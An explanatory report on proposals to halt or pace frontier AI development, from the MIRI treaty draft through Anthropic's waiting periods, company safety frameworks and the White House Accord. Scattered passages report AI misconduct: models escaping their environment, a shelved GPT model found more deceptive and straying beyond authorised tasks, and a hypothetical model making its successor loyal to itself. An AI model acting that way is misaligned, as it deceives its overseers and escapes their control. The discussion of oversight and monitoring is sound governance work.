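Tracking scientists and centralising computers would also suit an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the present course is worse, since a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave one to ten people with unrivalled power. As safeguards, they propose narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control. People who expect superintelligence soon will find this persuasive, but anyone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting surveillance now to avoid a distant danger.

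### Outsiders and rule-breakers

Only members could own large clusters or the factories that make AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, who could still rent computing power in monitored data centres. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but has a disputed legal status. Scher and colleagues suggest it could follow the treaty without signing it, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

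A member accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. If there were credible evidence that any state, member or not, was trying to build superintelligence, members could go as far as sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes. They would have to try other means first, except in an emergency. An attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and it could not annex territory or overthrow the government.

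Scher and colleagues say that states already take such action against threats and that clear rules would deter violations and limit abuse. Abecassis has since described the arrangement as a defensive military coalition. The Council reviews each attack afterwards, but it acts by consensus, so the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. Members promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, but a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty would not have made that promise.

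A country that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice. During that time it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and it could still face attack afterwards if it pursued superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to cooperate, and they give the example of North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One remedy they mention is for the two powers to install switches that could permanently shut down each other's data centres.

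### Aguirre's two ceilings

Aguirre proposes a much higher limit on training and a limit on running speed. No AI output could depend on more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total, which is a thousand times the MIRI cap and more than any model had used when he wrote in March 2025. No AI system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, very roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s. Developers would have to report models that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP or ran faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A new DeepSeek-V3 would be legal, and its developer would have to report it only if it ran above the speed threshold.

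His counting method makes the limit stricter than the number alone suggests, because the total includes the computation behind every other model that contributed to the result. If a company trains a small model on the answers of a large one, the large model's training counts too. This prevents developers from passing on the abilities of a huge model while reporting only the computation used for the small one. The speed limit addresses the danger that a system could think and act too quickly for people to keep up.

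Aguirre expects these ceilings to prevent a runaway to superintelligence but not to prevent AGI. He therefore adds rules for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, a combination he thinks lets AI replace people outright and escape their control. A self-driving car, which does only one job, would stay under existing rules. An AI high in all three would need official approval of its safety plan before training and, before release, a case guaranteeing that the risk of major harm stays within set limits.

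The developer of such a system would also be liable for any harm it did, even without being at fault, and executives could face criminal charges for gross negligence. Developers could avoid this strict liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or provably safe.

The exemptions from strict liability have a flaw, because a model can also qualify by staying under a computation threshold set at least ten times below the caps. As training becomes more efficient, a highly autonomous, general and intelligent model could fit under that threshold and escape the liability designed for it. The licensing rules would still apply, but somebody would have to judge whether the model had enough of the three properties to trigger them. Aguirre warns that these properties are hard to separate, since pushing one very far tends to raise the others.

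### "A Narrow Path"

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the nonprofit ControlAI, is closer to MIRI's draft in its aims. Its first phase would prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. The second would build international institutions that could survive rivalry between states. The third would develop a science of intelligence and build AI that is safe by design. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, explained the plan in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*.

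ControlAI's plan starts from what an AI must not do, rather than from computation as MIRI's does. *Note 1* (2024), a critique of the plan, lists its four conditions: no AI that improves AI, no AI that can break out of its environment, no "unbounded" AI, and a limit that keeps general intelligence below superhuman level. Read literally, the first condition would stop the leading companies at once, and the models in July's OpenAI–Hugging Face incident broke the second. The critique calls the conditions costly and the measures needed to meet them unpopular. Both objections have become stronger as companies have come to depend on AI for their own research.

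Aguirre says he would endorse ControlAI's plan too, but thinks it needs even more political will than his own, because it would put all frontier development under one international body.

| Design | What it restricts | How long | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, post-training above 10²³ FLOP and some research | No fixed end; possibly decades | A council of the United States and China, with a technical body |
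| Aguirre | Systems above 10²⁷ FLOP or 10²⁰ FLOP per second; licences and liability below that | Until the parties agree to raise the caps | National regulators, then an agency like the IAEA |
| *A Narrow Path* | AI with any of four dangerous properties | 20 years without superintelligence | International institutions, with one body for frontier development |

### Who could end the halt?

MIRI's draft treaty has no end date and no criteria for ending. In the accompanying paper, Scher and colleagues suggest the criteria might include a field of alignment research with years of proven success, agreement among experts that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse and the spread of AI. Development would then resume in a single project under global monitoring. Governments might also want answers to mass unemployment and the concentration of power, which could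 postpone the end indefinitely even if the technical problem were solved.

They argue that the halt should be long because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Five years might reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough, and it is easier to end a long halt early than to extend a short one. They also reject a brief pause in which AI does the alignment research, arguing that an AI capable enough to solve the problem might be too capable to be safe.

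Supporters of a rival proposal expect any slowdown treaty to collapse eventually. According to a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, they would slow development only enough for alignment research to get ahead. If they are right about the collapse, a research ban that also holds back safety work could leave the world poorly prepared when the race resumes. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement might fail, and that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of ending the halt themselves.

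Aguirre would let an international agency, in discussion with the member states, lower the caps as algorithms improve, or raise them if developers could offer something like mathematical proof of safety. MIRI's draft would leave the decision to the United States and China. Other members could recommend changes at a review conference every three years, but only the Council could adopt them.

Because the Council needs consensus, neither government could loosen the caps on its own, or tighten them to make up for more efficient training. The head of the technical body could lower them for 30 days, after which a single veto would restore the old figures.

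## What would slowing down, without a halt, involve?

MIRI's treaty would stop nearly all frontier training for years. In September 2026 Amodei proposed a milder course that he calls pacing. Companies would keep training new models but take enough time over each one to make it safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 mph to 10,000.

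### Why Amodei would not stop

Amodei rejects a halt because of rivalry with authoritarian states, the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely. Delay also matters to him personally, because he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

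The argument from rivalry works well against a halt by one company or country, but it is weaker against a halt that the United States and China both accept, provided each can check on the other. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) observes that Amodei says little about international coordination and seems to think a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. Lifland expects reducing the risk that far to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. The project therefore favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to it.

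Amodei dismissed a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach safety researchers much. That is a good answer to people who wanted a pause for alignment research, but a weaker one to those who wanted to give lawmakers and the public time to decide what they would allow. Amodei now counts time for public deliberation as a benefit of pacing, and it would have been useful in 2023 too, even with weak models.

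### Three steps, then five principles

Amodei's September essay sets out three steps, which need not happen in order.

1. Each frontier company gives a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
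3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. In November Amodei described this step as coordination with China on safety, with American export controls staying in place.

The November essay turns these steps into an outline for a US law. According to Parekh, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It rests on five principles:

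- **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models. The government can block a release, internal use or a training run that poses an unacceptable risk, but has to follow a defined administrative process.
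- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
- **A speed limit.** A new model has to wait before it can help to improve its successors.
- **Pacing the frontier.** The government limits the computing power that goes into AI research, or it blocks models that reach set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

If a company's models pass, the first three principles would slow it only by the time the checks take. The last two would slow development deliberately. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei is open to both routes in the final principle but more "enthusiastic" about blocking, because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. He suggests that a federal standards body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could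 decide when a pause is warranted. Although Amodei rejects a general pause, his law would therefore allow the government to impose one on a particular company.

He wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Companies that complied with every federal rule would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. That standard is more lenient than the strict liability in Aguirre's plan.

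### How the speed limit would work

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a range of activities. At one end, companies have used AI for years to write code for filtering data or to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other end, AI would fully improve itself with no human involved. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to go that far, and he wants a principled way to draw a line before that point.

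He proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not be used to improve the capabilities of later models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially.

As with Anthropic's own 14-day wait, the company could continue safety work with the new model and all research with older ones, and it could also sell the new model. In August, the AI Futures Project proposed a similar but longer wait in *How to pace the US frontier*. It pointed out that the public would probably get new models before those models began to speed up research inside the company. Outsiders would then have a chance to find a model's faults before it had shaped its successor.

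A wait slows AI development most if no useful work happens during it. Suppose each generation of models normally takes T days to build and depends on the one before. A wait of w days then stretches each generation to T + w days, so the number of generations per year falls by at most a fraction w/(T + w). If T is 120 days, a 14-day wait cuts the rate by up to 14/134, or about 10%, and a 75-day wait cuts it by up to 75/195, or about 38%.

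| Wait | Largest possible cut if a generation takes 120 days | Largest possible cut if a generation takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10% | 32% |
| 60 days | 33% | 67% |
| 75 days | 38% | 71% |
| 90 days | 43% | 75% |
| 270 days | 69% | 90% |

The real effect would be smaller because research does not stop. If the new model would make research 25% faster than the old one, the company completes in 75 days with the old model what would have taken 60 days with the new one. It loses 15 days, so a 120-day generation takes 135 days and the cut is 11% rather than 38%.

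The last column of the table shows why some researchers like this kind of rule. A fixed wait slows development only a little while generations are long, but a great deal once AI has made them short, which is when people most need the time. The AI Futures Project adds that people who doubt that AI will ever improve itself rapidly can also accept the rule, because on their view it would hardly slow anything. The group suggested a wait of about nine months.

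Lifland reports that, in the group's computer model, starting Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland calls these estimates highly uncertain. They also generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by upgrading in many small steps.

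The rules would also have to define when a model is finished, because post-training can go on for months and a company that could choose the date could start the clock early. Inspectors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, which the AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do with some practice. It would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

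### What Anthropic has done on its own

Anthropic has taken several voluntary steps, all of which let most of the company's work continue. According to Parekh, Amodei describes them as experiments, not permanent commitments.

| Step | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model delayed by at least six weeks, to January | The start of one large training run | Other research, post-training and the sale of existing models |
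| Trial wait of 14 days | Use of a new frontier model to make later ones more capable | Safety and security work with the new model, and all research with older ones |
| Pause in general releases | Release of new frontier models to the public | Training, internal use and the sale of existing models |
| Staff moved to safety work | Nothing directly | Capability research, with fewer people |

The pause in releases will last until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. Amodei says they were not yet good enough for more capable models. The company also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic will extend the pretraining delay if safety and security have not improved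 enough by January.

The transfer of staff may prove the most lasting of these changes, because it keeps experienced people away from capability research for as long as they stay in their new jobs. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, dozens of technical staff have moved indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are now following. Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and its models did much of the finding.

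Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that shareholders expected these steps to cost the company much.

### Why six weeks may delay danger by only two or three days

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks.

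The gap is so large because Anthropic postponed a training run but continued its research. Its staff can spend the six weeks testing ideas on a smaller scale and improving existing models, and they can use the chips reserved for the run for other work. When pretraining starts in January, they can apply what they have learned since November, so the model may be better than the one they would have trained earlier. The postponement also happens only once, whereas a 14-day wait applies to every new frontier model and keeps the strongest AI out of capability research each time. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept to this wait throughout the coming acceleration, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait one-third as long as the pretraining delay could therefore have around five times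 the effect.

Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low. The delay's main purpose was to improve security and alignment, which the figure doesn't measure. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make the weights much harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile even if its effect on the pace of AI is negligible.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the delay changed Anthropic's plans. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that a false announcement would probably prompt an employee to speak out. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them see its training schedule before and after the decision. METR, SecureBio and Accenture already have staff there.

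### Limiting computing power instead

Lifland disagrees with Amodei about the last of the five principles and would rather limit the computing power used for research. Under the AI Futures Project's August proposals, a company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. It would have to publish the results of the safety research and most of the code, so if it used the safety share to improve its models, its competitors could read what it discovered. In the strictest version, all computing power would go to serving customers, which would amount to a pause.

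Auditors could check such shares without judging how dangerous a model is, and a government could not easily use them to punish one company it disliked. But a fixed share provides most of the extra time early, while models are still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project would prefer the extra time later, when the danger is greater and more capable AI could help with safety research.

Blocking unsafe models concentrates delay on the dangerous parts of development. If a company caught its model trying to make a successor loyal to the model itself, the right response would be to withdraw the model, not merely to slow down. A rule based on risk also rewards companies for choosing designs that are slower but easier to supervise. However, someone has to estimate the risk, and companies would press for low estimates. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a limit of 1% existential risk per company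 per month. If three companies each ran this risk for 17 months, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one caused an irreversible catastrophe. The group compares this with the US aviation regulator's limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour for an aircraft.

In August the group thought limits on risk were the best system in principle, though hard to run competently. Lifland now argues against relying on safety assessments for the time being. That seems right for the next year or so, since METR and Anthropic's staff have struggled to agree on how much evidence a risk report needs. A crude limit on computing power would at least not depend on settling that disagreement.

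### Too little, too low a standard, or the wrong person

Häggström thinks Anthropic's voluntary wait is far too short. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, six 14-day waits will delay its arrival by 84 days. He gets even that figure by assuming that nothing useful happens during the waits. He also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors have to do the same. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do.

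Amodei replies that the 14-day wait is a "first small step" and an experiment, and that he wants a law to impose a longer one on everyone. As for stopping alone, he does not accept that continuing will probably lead to disaster. Roger Dearnaley, who also commented on StanislavKrym's post, used made-up numbers to illustrate the reasoning. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance when someone else does, Anthropic would make the world less safe by dropping out. That conclusion no longer follows if Anthropic is no safer than its rivals, or if its stopping would lead others to stop.

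A company could also pause to test whether others would follow. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving proposes that one leading company stop its frontier training on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody joins it. The company would lose far less than if it stopped for good. Amodei's six-week delay is also unilateral and temporary, but he has not tied its length to what other companies do.

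*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes the strategy behind the plan. Amodei believes that a careful company at the frontier can start a "Race to the Top", in which others copy its good practices to win staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this method but considers Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate". If he is right, the strategy draws other companies into a faster race towards superintelligence and gives them too low a standard to aim for.

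Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He also says that a company in second place can still influence others to improve, though less strongly, which weakens the case for staying in front. Some evidence suggests that rivals respond to Anthropic's example. After the company committed to embedded evaluators in September, a White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. But the July incident had already given everyone a reason to want closer supervision, so Anthropic's influence is hard to separate from the incident's.

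Dave Karpf, who has long analysed the public writing of technology executives, objects to who is making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Amodei asks the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, so the rules would burden its competitors more. Karpf also thinks outside monitoring fails unless a government backs it. The law requires banks to admit bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent.

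Karpf wrote in September, and the November outline meets part of this objection. It would make evaluators compulsory, let the government block training, keep companies liable for negligence and leave states free to pass stricter laws. The September essay had already asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies, so Karpf exaggerates in saying Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. The criticism still applies to everything Anthropic does voluntarily. Until Congress passes a law, the company can shorten its 14-day wait, resume releases or start pretraining whenever Amodei judges it ready.

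## What have AI companies bound themselves to?

Most of the limits that AI companies have accepted are as easy to drop as Anthropic's 14-day wait. A company usually sets its own standard in a frontier safety framework, which lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each requires. The standard slows development only if the company tests its models honestly, admits when one has reached a threshold and then accepts a delay that its competitors may not share. Apart from some recent state laws, little outside the company can force it to do any of this.

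### The promise made at Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to stop developing AI models under certain conditions. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai among them. Other companies had joined by February 2025.

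Each company agreed to publish a framework with the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable" unless mitigated. If mitigations could not keep a risk below its threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Each company sets its own thresholds, so it can change one that would restrict it.

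The signatories have a mixed record on publishing their frameworks. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025, some of which had joined after Seoul. Musk's xAI had only a draft for the French summit and finished its framework that August. It is harder to judge whether the signatories have kept their promise to stop, because none is known to have announced that a model's risks were intolerable by its own definition.

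### One threshold in three frameworks

Automated AI research is a good test of these frameworks because it is the capability that most worries the companies' leaders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The table compares it with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025.

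| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | High: AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. Critical: a superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Lower: AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Higher: AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
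| What follows | Security research, logging of all critical development work, alignment tests and outside review of risk reports | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security, and a review of the safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |
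| Effect of rivals' conduct | Anthropic will not commit to its strictest recommendations alone | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures |

Anthropic defines a doubling of the rate of progress as two years' normal progress in one year. If developers normally gain a factor of 3 from more computation and a factor of 3 from better algorithms each year, a normal year brings a 9-fold gain. At twice that rate, the gain in one year is 81-fold (9 × 9).

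Anthropic's threshold comes much earlier than OpenAI's critical level, but crossing it has milder consequences. A company progressing at twice the normal rate would meet Anthropic's definition, while OpenAI's speed test requires a fivefold acceleration. OpenAI's example is a generation that takes only four weeks. If "several months" means three, OpenAI could build about three generations at that pace before the speed test required it to halt. The other test, for a superhuman researcher, could apply sooner, but OpenAI would have to agree that it had built one.

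In July Anthropic also ruled out one way of meeting its threshold. If a chip shortage halved the pace of progress and AI assistance doubled it again, the overall pace would look normal and the threshold would not be met, however much work AI was doing. Anthropic reasoned that progress might well continue at the same rate instead of accelerating. The danger is that the shortage could end, and the full effect of automation would then appear at once. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

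All three frameworks take competitors' behaviour into account. That is a reasonable response to a real problem, but it also means each company could cite the other two as a reason to relax its own commitments.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The October 2024 version made the tests less rigid but kept the commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

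Anthropic narrowed one of those safeguards in May 2025. The security standard for its more dangerous models no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the weights. The company argued that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's restrictions. The change may have been sensible, but Anthropic made it eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard.

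Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. Until then, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. It now separates the plans it expects to carry out by itself from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, but it acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen".

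The person who led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy defended it in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. They had pushed for the change for about a year and thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. They also conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast".

Anthropic was right to withdraw a promise it no longer expected to keep, since outsiders might have relied on it. But a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic dropped this one before it had caused a major delay. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's commitment in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its threshold. The summaries of that commitment contain no exception for what competitors do.

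Some conditional promises remain:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and delay if it has to.
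- If a competitor finds a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The two promises to delay will rarely apply. The leading companies are so close together that clear evidence of a long lead would be unusual. The second promise requires strong evidence about all relevant competitors, so it doesn't apply if even one of them is careless or secretive. In April, Anthropic clarified in the policy that it may also pause in other circumstances, but it is not required to.

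### Anthropic crosses its threshold

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The disclosure appeared in an amended prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are consistent because the policy counts a doubling the company expects as well as one it has observed.

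Using forecasts is sensible, since benchmarks reveal an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. But Anthropic did not specify in the prospectus which future models it had in mind or when it expects them, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

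The policy did not require Anthropic to stop anything when it crossed the threshold. The company planned to work towards what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs every critical step of AI development and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also planned ambitious security research and better tests of its safeguards. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay 20 days later, but the policy did not require the delay.

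It is also unclear whether the promises to delay now apply. They cover "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models it has concluded cross the threshold. The November decision concerned the company's overall progress, and Anthropic did not identify any such model in it.

### Two stops at OpenAI

OpenAI gave up more by pausing in September 2026, after an agent escaped, than any framework had required of Anthropic. The pause went further than delaying a release, because it also stopped the company from improving or testing its most capable models.

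OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September 2026 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

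These cases are good evidence that a leading company will sometimes accept a commercial loss for safety, but weaker evidence that published frameworks work. The thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 framework concern what a model can do, whereas GPT-6.1 fell short because of how it behaved. OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and chose when to resume, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A less careful company could have released the model after similar results.

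### How far outsiders can rely on a company's assessment

Since the February rewrite, Anthropic has had to publish a risk report every three to six months. Its August report is 186 pages long. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters for chemical and biological misuse. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment.

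In October, METR published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

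That conclusion is a poor basis for trusting the next report. If a model is safe mainly because it is not yet capable enough to do serious damage, that reason for confidence weakens as models improve, and Anthropic's methods might not show when it no longer holds.

The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and did no independent testing for the review, so they checked Anthropic's reasoning more than its facts. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

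METR had much more access for its November work on automated research, but could publish less of what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic justified its heavy redactions by saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

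Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR used its extra access to figures in the private version to calculate a factor of 1.97, and thought the public version understated the speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

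The conclusion that risk was low in July deserves some trust, since a sceptical reviewer with access to private evidence agreed with it. The dates on which companies cross their own thresholds deserve less, because when the estimate is 1.97 and the limit is 2, a small choice of method determines whether the threshold has been crossed, and the company makes that choice. Anthropic's policy now requires outside review if a highly capable model's risk report is heavily redacted. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must be approved by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's oversight bodies. They can criticise a decision to continue but cannot block it.

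### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, one day after the news about GPT-6.1, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, not for systems far beyond human ability. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed at Seoul, are not on the list.

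The two-page text describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
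3. An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The Accord originally had no deadlines. The companies later agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. Each company has until 31 December to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company should also "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

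The Accord has no stated penalty for a breach. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the same approach at the launch. A company that ignored the Accord would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. If it had misled customers or investors about its compliance, it might also face action under ordinary consumer or securities law.

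The Accord is a weaker limit on development than the Seoul commitments. It contains no capability threshold and no promise to stop, so a company could comply while building more capable models as fast as it liked. Its value lies in the auditors, though an auditor who visits once a year to check procedures would learn far less than the embedded evaluators Amodei wants. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

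### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

An agreement would let companies slow down without falling behind one another, but it could be illegal. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn deals between competitors to limit output without weighing their benefits. Courts could treat a joint promise to postpone training or hold back new models as such a deal. Companies and executives can face criminal charges, and injured customers or competitors can sue for three times their losses.

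Good intentions do not reliably protect an agreement from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that pressure to cut prices would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had chosen to favour competition and a private group could not overrule that choice.

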